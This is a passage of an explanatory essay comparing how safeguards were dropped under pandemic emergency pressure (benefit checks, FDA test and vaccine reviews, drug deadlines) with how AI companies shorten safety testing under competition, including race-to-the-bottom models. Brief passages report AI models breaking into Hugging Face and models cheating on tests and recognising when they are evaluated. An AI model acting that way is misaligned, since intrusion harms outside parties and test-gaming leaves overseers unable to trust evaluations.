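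Agencies could also share more of what they already know. During the pandemic, the Labor Department and the SBA had no arrangement for comparing unemployment claims with EIDL applications. Their inspectors general later matched the two and found over $1.3 billion in potentially fraudulent payments across the programmes and another $2.25 billion in suspicious EIDL loans. The SBA wants other agencies to answer yes-or-no questions about an applicant, such as whether a tax number matches a business name, which would reveal less private information than handing over whole files.

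GAO's proposal to end self-certification is the strictest of these remedies, and it could leave people without money in a sudden crisis. GAO acknowledges that accepting applicants' statements helped agencies pay quickly. A possible compromise is the older disaster rule that the Labor Department set aside in 2020, under which applicants are paid at once and must submit documents within 21 days. Combined with an automatic identity check before the first payment, it would limit most losses to a few weeks of benefits without making everyone wait for a clerk to review their claim.

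The SBA also recommends writing the legal framework for emergency aid before the next emergency, so that staff can start with a full set of checks. That would help if Congress left the framework alone, but a future emergency law could override it, just as the CARES Act overrode the SBA's ordinary use of tax records. Legislators would have less reason to override the framework if the agency could show them that its checks take minutes.

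## Antibody tests, vaccines and drug reviews under deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug, vaccine or medical test in the United States, so many of its safeguards are checks made before a product goes on sale. In 2020 it let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without its review, but it insisted on large trials for vaccines. It has also reviewed new drugs against deadlines since the early 1990s, long enough for researchers to compare approvals made close to a deadline with other approvals. These cases help show whether haste weakens safeguards in general or whether the benefit agencies were unusually unprepared.

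### Antibody tests without review

An antibody test checks the blood for signs of a past infection. It should not be used to diagnose a current one.

When the pandemic began, the FDA could already authorise medical products in an emergency on less evidence than usual. Normally a maker has to give reasonable assurance that its product is safe and effective. For an emergency authorisation, it needs to show only a reasonable belief that the product may work and that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). GAO's 2022 review of COVID-19 tests cites an FDA estimate that a commercial maker's emergency application runs to 100 to 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval.

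The FDA loosened even that check after problems with the first authorised diagnostic test, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced. Many laboratories could not use the test for weeks and had no authorised alternative. At the end of February 2020, the FDA began letting some laboratories use their own tests before it had reviewed them. On March 16, it let companies sell antibody tests without individual authorisation.

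*CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) describes the conditions the FDA did set. Developers had to validate their tests and notify the agency. Test reports had to state that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the test could not diagnose or rule out an infection. Only laboratories with a federal certificate for complex testing could use the tests. But the FDA did not have to examine the validation data before sales began, so developers vouched for their own tests, much as PUA applicants vouched for their own eligibility.

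Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the agency, according to Fierce Biotech. By the end of April, 164 developers had antibody tests on the market. Some developers had falsified their data or made false claims. The Trump administration promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and required insurers to cover them in full, even for uses that lacked scientific support.

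The tests varied widely in quality. *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance* (Whitman and colleagues, 2020) compared ten rapid tests and two laboratory tests on blood samples from before the pandemic, which should all have come back negative. The best test gave no false positives, but the worst gave them for 15.7 percent of the samples. False positives matter most when few people have had the disease. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 had been infected, the worst test would produce about 149 false positives and at most 50 correct ones. Roughly three out of four people who tested positive would not have antibodies, and some might take risks because they believed they were immune.

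On May 4, seven weeks after opening the market, the FDA again required commercial makers to apply for authorisation. It also began working with the National Cancer Institute to test the products independently, the first time the federal government had run its own evaluations to inform authorisation decisions.

The following February, Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostics, called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that, knowing what they had since learned, they "would not have permitted serology [antibody] tests to be marketed without FDA review". They put some of the blame on the administration's promotion of the tests, but they did not claim that Congress or the White House had forced the policy on them. In the terms used for the benefit programmes, managers had waived this safeguard.

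The FDA restored its rule much faster than most of the benefit checks were restored, but putting it into practice took longer. The agency had chosen to accept every request for emergency authorisation. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that it received a record number, often of low quality and from developers who had never dealt with the agency, and reviewers fell behind. At the end of September 2021, the FDA had authorised 412 COVID-19 tests of all kinds but was also allowing the use of 370 others it had not yet reviewed. Officials told GAO that the risks of this policy had begun to outweigh its benefits as the number of unreviewed tests grew, but they did not start to phase it out until November 2021.

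The FDA also had no policy on when to begin and end such exceptions in a future emergency. GAO recommended that it write one, and the health department agreed. Shuren and Stenzel wanted the government to set up independent evaluation of tests before the next outbreak, which would also save developers from having to find patient samples themselves.

Letting laboratories use unreviewed tests increased the supply early in the pandemic, as GAO acknowledges. This was valuable for diagnostic tests, because a sick person needs to know quickly whether to stay away from others. Antibody tests were less urgent, because even an accurate result gave little guidance on what to do. In spring 2020 nobody knew which antibodies, or how many, would protect a person from catching the virus again.

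### How the vaccine programme saved time

Vaccine developers normally work in sequence. They test a candidate on a few dozen people for obvious dangers, then on several hundred to settle the dose, and then on thousands to find out whether it prevents disease. They commit to large-scale manufacturing only after these trials, because many candidates fail and it is expensive to manufacture a vaccine that doesn't work. They spend much of the time waiting for one stage to finish and for someone to pay for the next.

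In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $10 billion to shorten those waits. Companies overlapped the early stages, began large trials as soon as the first results looked good enough, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. If a candidate had failed, the government would have lost money on discarded doses, but nobody would have received a bad vaccine. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took no American development money, but the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if their vaccine was authorised.

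The vaccine makers still ran large trials. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000, and both trials began in late July. Half of the volunteers received a placebo, and the companies waited until enough volunteers had fallen ill to compare the two groups. In Pfizer's final count, 162 of the 170 people who developed COVID-19 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, which meant about 95 percent protection. The trials reached their target number of cases sooner because the disease was spreading widely. Years of earlier research on coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, the technology behind both vaccines, also helped. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

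### The two-month rule

The main dispute was over how long to monitor volunteers. The emergency law sets no minimum period, but FDA officials wanted companies to follow at least half the volunteers for two months after their final dose before applying for emergency authorisation. Serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and a longer wait would also show whether protection lasted beyond the initial immune response.

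The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On October 6 the FDA published the requirement anyway, in briefing papers for its outside advisory committee, and the White House then cleared the guidance. President Trump complained on Twitter that the rule would make it harder to approve a vaccine before the November election and called it a "political hit job".

A better argument against the rule than the election date was that any delay could lead to more deaths, since COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day by early December. But the delay was probably short. Pfizer announced its first results on November 9 and applied on November 20, once it had enough follow-up, so the rule delayed the application by at most 11 days after the company knew that its vaccine worked. Pfizer might have known earlier if it had kept its plan to look at the data after 32 cases, which it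 dropped after talks with the FDA. However, doses were scarce at first, which limited how many people an earlier start could have protected. The vaccine would also have saved fewer lives if millions of healthy people had refused it, and many Americans already suspected that politics was driving the schedule.

In 2021 doctors found that the messenger RNA vaccines occasionally caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. An early American estimate was about 13 cases per million second doses among people aged 12 to 39. At that rate, you would expect only about 0.3 cases among the roughly 22,000 people who received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, even if all of them had been in that age group. The trial was too small to reveal such a rare side effect, so extending the two months of follow-up would have made little difference. Monitoring after authorisation found the problem, and the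 FDA added a warning in June 2021.

Once the vaccines had emergency authorisation, companies offered them to volunteers in the placebo groups, which ended most of the long-term comparison. But the most important safeguard, a large trial before public use, stayed in place, and Pfizer's vaccine received full approval in August 2021.

Money made this possible, but so did officials willing to resist pressure. The president can fire the FDA's commissioner, and the agency had not always resisted. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on thin evidence, then withdrew the authorisation in June. For vaccines, it published its standards before anyone knew the results, saying in June that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. It also put applications before outside experts in public meetings. Both steps would have made any lowering of the standards easy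 to see.

On September 8 the heads of nine vaccine makers, including Pfizer and Moderna, also publicly pledged to seek authorisation only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Breaking the pledge carried no legal penalty but would have been embarrassing. The pledge also gave each company some assurance that its rivals would not apply first with weaker evidence.

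### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and patients and companies complained about the wait. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90 percent of applications within six months for priority drugs and within 12 months, later 10, for the rest. The FDA isn't legally required to meet these deadlines, but missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

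*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times under the same law. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes in the data but said the FDA's records contained errors too. He corrected the figures and stood by the conclusion. In the revised data, 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs, or about 13, had severe safety problems, according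 to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

In a longer follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. For priority drugs, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such surge before the law. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved close to the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is very imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 32 based on the study's standard error.

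Hard cases don't seem to explain the pattern. Reviewers would probably spend all the available time on a drug that worried them, but the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been the hardest cases. Carpenter and colleagues also found similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved before the law after a similar length of review. They suspect the damage occurs in the final weeks, when reviewers settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels at that stage.

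Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), however, found no link between the timing of a review and later safety action. Their study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs. Some of these researchers had also written the FDA's 2008 reply to Carpenter, so neither they nor Carpenter was neutral. The sample contained only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

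A separate team found one in the same year. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted the FDA's public safety communications as well as warnings and withdrawals, for a total of 123 events. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other products (95 percent interval, 1.19 to 3.05). But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. A quick review was therefore not dangerous in itself, perhaps because the quickest reviews involved the clearest evidence.

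An earlier analysis, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This comparison tests a different claim from Carpenter's. The fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have improved other decisions, so the average warning rate could have stayed the same even if rushed approvals got worse.

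Deadlines can have this effect even when no law sets them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA grants about 15 percent of its approvals in December, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Regulators in Europe and Asia show a similar surge. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of harm, although they were no more novel than others and companies had not timed their applications for December. Reports of harm are a rough measure because they also depend on how many people take a drug. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

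Together, these studies make it likely that approvals close to a deadline carry somewhat more risk, though probably not the fivefold increase first reported. Nobody had removed or waived the review, but reviewers seem to have had too much to finish at once. The closest parallel is California, where volume overwhelmed the fraud staff. The FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in 2008, and from 2012 it started the clock 60 days later for most entirely new drugs. Downing's and Schick's teams both studied drugs from before the second change, so their results cannot show whether the extra time helped.

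### When speed did not cost safety

The FDA has found at least one other way to speed up drug development without an apparent loss of safety. Since 2012, under its breakthrough therapy designation, it has given intensive advice to companies whose drugs show early promise against serious diseases. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, found that the designation shortened clinical development by 23 percent and had no effect on the drugs' safety record after approval. Inexperienced companies gained the most, and trial designs became simpler. The antibody test developers were often inexperienced too, but many of them entered the market before they received much help.

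Developers of breakthrough drugs and COVID-19 vaccines saved time before the FDA made its decision. They spent less time waiting for money or running needlessly complicated trials, and the FDA still examined the evidence before the public got the products. Antibody tests reached the public faster because they skipped that review. When a drug deadline was near, reviewers were under pressure during the last steps of the review, when they had no spare time left.

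Extra money helps only if it does not depend on a quick decision. Warp Speed paid companies to take financial risks, and the FDA lost no funding when it made them wait for two months of follow-up. The 1992 law gave the FDA more money and staff but tied the money to meeting deadlines, so the agency had a reason to finish on time even when a reviewer still had doubts.

The small number of vaccines also helped. Warp Speed backed six candidates, so the FDA could give each a public hearing and weeks of expert attention. It could not do that for hundreds of tests, and no unemployment agency could have done it for millions of claims. At that scale, the nearest equivalent is an automatic check built and tested before the rush begins.

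## How competition differs from an emergency as a source of pressure

An institution may drop a safeguard in an emergency because delay hurts people, or under competition because a rival may act first. These two kinds of pressure differ in when they end, who sets the pace and who gains from speed, but less in who bears the harm.

An emergency eventually passes. Once the pandemic unemployment programmes had closed, agencies had a quieter period in which to restore their checks. By contrast, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of each other. A company that skips a check under this pressure will face the same pressure at its next release, and may never have a convenient time to restore the check.

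In 2020 the government set the deadlines for benefit agencies, which had no rivals. A jobless Californian tired of waiting could not switch to a faster agency in another state. An AI company's customers can switch, so the company's pace depends partly on what its rivals do. A regulator can remove this pressure by holding every company to the same rule, as the FDA did when it required two months of follow-up for COVID-19 vaccines.

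People waiting for benefits gained the most from fast payment. Agency managers earned nothing extra, although the private lenders in the PPP collected fees. In a commercial race, the company itself gains sales and investment from moving quickly, though the public may gain too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases. If he is right, delay could also lead to deaths, and a company could defend its haste with the same argument the benefit agencies used.

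In both settings, much of the harm falls on outsiders. State managers mostly risked federal money, and when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. But a large enough AI disaster would also ruin the company that caused it and its rivals, so AI companies share a reason to be careful. Researchers have built several models to work out when that reason is enough to make them careful.

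### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

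A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that one of the *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now slightly more likely. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

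*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this value is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. Safety rises with *μ*, because cutting corners helps a team less when skill matters more.

The risks a team takes depend on what it knows about the other teams. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead over the second team. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when *μ* is 1.

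| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely in every row when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But when enmity is 0.5, making every team's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take large risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

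These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, there is one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause harm. In 2026, several companies keep releasing powerful AI systems, and companies behind the leader can cause accidents too.

### Two companies and one check

A smaller example shows why a company might skip a check it would rather keep. Two equally advanced companies are about to release similar models. The first to release gains 10, and if they tie, each gains 5. Skipping a check makes a company faster but costs it an expected 2 from harms such as lawsuits and lost customers. The table shows what one company earns.

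| | Rival keeps the check | Rival skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the check | 5 | 0 |
| Company skips the check | 8 | 3 |

If the rival keeps the check, the company earns 8 by skipping it and 5 by keeping it, and if the rival skips the check, the company earns 3 by skipping it and 0 by keeping it. The company therefore earns more by skipping the check, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both skip the check and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

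Skipping the check is worth 5 to a company whether or not its rival skips too, because it turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie. A company therefore does better by keeping the check once skipping costs more than 5. Suppose courts make companies pay for more of the harm they do to others, which raises the cost of skipping to 6. A company that skips then earns 4 when it could have earned 5 by keeping the check, or loses 1 when it could have broken even.

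Skipping safeguards has to cost a company more than half of what it would gain by releasing first, so liability has to grow with the market. If the first company to release stood to gain 100, skipping them would have to cost it more than 50. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, and the damage from the worst AI disasters could exceed that.

The example leaves out a lot. The cost of 2 includes only the company's own expected losses, and the public could lose far more. In reality, there are more than two companies, they rarely start out even, and they can shorten a check without dropping it. Nobody knows the expected harm in advance, so an overconfident company might estimate it at almost nothing. The example also assumes that the check takes long enough to decide the race. Many of the checks that benefit agencies dropped in 2020 would have taken very little time. If an AI check is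 that quick, skipping it wins no customers and still costs the company 2.

### When companies have reason to cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust that the other company will cooperate. The other four are a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that cheats alone, and a worse result when everyone cheats.

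In the two-company example, a company does better by skipping the check, however much it trusts its rival to keep it. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps the check, the company can expect 5*p* from keeping it and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 3, from skipping it. Trust would matter if customers would leave a company that was alone in skipping the check, so that it earned 4 instead of 8. Keeping the check would then be the better choice if the company was more than 75 percent sure that its rival would keep it too.

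Companies also compete again at the next release, which makes cooperation easier. If each company would respond to a skipped check by skipping its own from then on, the first to skip would gain an extra 3 once, then lose 2 at every later release. If that company values each release at least 60 percent as much as the one before, the later losses add up to at least as much as the gain. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can tell that the company skipped the check.

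Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues give nuclear power and chemicals as examples of industries that regulate themselves. The nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because a government regulator can back the inspection body with sanctions.

### Recent models and an experiment

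In a newer model, the risk of disaster can restrain companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing isn't worthwhile for either firm, and both hold back without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

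The firms in this model care only about profit, but they know how large the risk is. Real companies disagree about the size of the risk, and a firm that wrongly thinks it is low will race.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict the finding from *Racing to the Precipice* that ignorance is safest, but teams in that model choose their level of safety only once. They can't respond later to what a rival does, so knowing that it is close can only push them to take more risk. AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide on this point.

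*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is an economist's attempt to estimate how much rivalry matters. It models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they devote to making models more capable would stretch it to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 percent. If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. If all three must spend a quarter of their computing power on safety but still race, the risk falls only to 54 percent.

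The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The result therefore can't be used to measure how hard real companies are racing. It does suggest that a common limit on speed would achieve far more than extra safety spending or one company's restraint, if the danger is anywhere near that large.

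Experiments with people give only weak evidence so far. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who each played a technology company in a two-player race. In every round, safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but unsafe choices increased a winner's chance of losing everything. For players who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

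The experiment did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Looking for other patterns afterward, the researchers found that players often copied each other. Among players who were level with their rival and had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less consistent.

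The researchers found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so someone should test them again. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI company can put others at risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models follow more extreme strategies than people in the same game, so they would be poor substitutes for people if the experiment were repeated.

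### How a market can reward safety

Competition does not always reduce safety. Customers may pay more for a product they trust, and an accident can damage a company's reputation for years. Courts can award damages, and insurers that cover them can charge careless companies more. Askell and colleagues think these forces, together with regulation, are the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also benefit from speed.

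They expect these forces to be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complicated model is and many of the people it could harm are not customers. But they also doubt that being first is always worth much. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and build on its research. If a company loses little by coming second, it has little reason to skip a check.

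One company's standard can also spread to others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". To encourage it, he asks new employees who say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He gives no figures for either claim, and his company benefits if people believe them.

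A recent example partly supports him. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Later that month six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends similar steps. But as Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A rival can probably adopt the same inspections without falling behind, but matching a competitor's slower pace means giving up a chance to overtake it.

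Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages two races at once. It has to build leading models to influence other companies, which makes them build faster too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Both agree that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause, and that liability alone will not make AI safe.

### The petition and the question of slowing alone

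In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than people can understand or control. It also says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

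More than 1,200 employees signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Companies therefore want someone neutral to verify that everyone is slowing down at the same time.

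About 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind had signed the petition, according to an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Senior people signed at a higher rate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

Company leaders had made similar arguments before. In June, Anthropic warned in a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

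OpenAI has shown that a company can stop alone, at least for a while. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced it to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But a short pause after a public failure is easier to defend to investors than a long one taken as a precaution.

On September 12 Amodei went further than the petition and called for companies to slow down now. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But Anthropic committed to only one part of his plan, the outside evaluators, without waiting for others. Limits on the speed of progress would need agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then with governments such as China's. He also argued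 that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was just a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. The leading company has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone equally, so its support for such a rule is weak evidence of self-sacrifice. The rule can still be a good idea, since both companies in the two-company example would be better off with it.

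Even companies that want to slow down together may not be legally free to do so. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from colluding at their customers' expense, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working together on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny. But on September 3, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to negotiate a common pace immediately and let outsiders verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support to be legal.

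## Which safeguards AI companies have shortened, dropped or rewritten

AI companies have changed many of their safeguards since 2023 and have rarely cited competition from rivals as the reason. Changes to written policies are easy to document because the companies publish both the old and new versions. Testing is harder to see from outside, and much of what the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

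### Time for testing

OpenAI gave its testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with o3, a model designed to reason through problems step by step. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described the tests as less thorough as well as shorter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

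OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of near-final models. Automation could explain part of the change, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so testers with fewer days don't necessarily run fewer tests. But people still need time to find new ways around a model's protections or to judge whether its laboratory advice would help a real attacker. Testing a near-final model can also miss the effects of changes the company makes in the last weeks before release.

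Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI wrote the faster approach into its safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests, which the company calls scalable evaluations, for every model it covers. Slower "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and independent testing, take place periodically or when the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, wants more evidence. If a model has stayed below the framework's danger thresholds, smaller or adapted versions of it ordinarily need no further safety measures.

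OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep up. That is a good reason to test small updates quickly, but a weaker one for cutting the time spent testing the most powerful models, which the newspaper's report was about.

The evidence that competition caused the change also comes from unnamed people, who said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's own explanation mentions a faster release schedule but gives no reason for it, which is consistent with their account.

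The Washington Post had reported a similar complaint earlier, in July 2024, again from unnamed people. They said OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. GPT-4o launched one day before Google's annual developer conference, so rivalry with Google is an obvious possible explanation, though the timing alone does not prove it.

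Anthropic's first safety policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

The same review found that some tests left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. A test without them can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic considered the risk low and began to track such gaps. A longer interval between tests may well produce better tests, but it also gives a model more time to gain abilities that nobody has measured. Anthropic tried to limit this by also requiring new tests after a large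 jump in a model's estimated training effort.

### What outside testers can do

The outside testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks were also unnamed, and the article includes no reply from the AI companies about the shorter deadlines. Axios did name Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, who described other difficulties testers face. He said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. A tester then has to work out how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test, which is hard to do in a few days.

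Good tests have also become expensive. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder test of hacking ability in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where governments also bid. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One leading AI company dismissed his concern and said its model could just look for new flaws on the open internet.

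Chan blames the short deadlines, restricted access and high costs on testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill. Competition may make this worse, because a company in a hurry has less reason to wait for the testers it invited. But the high price of software flaws and models' ability to recognise tests would be problems even with only one AI company.

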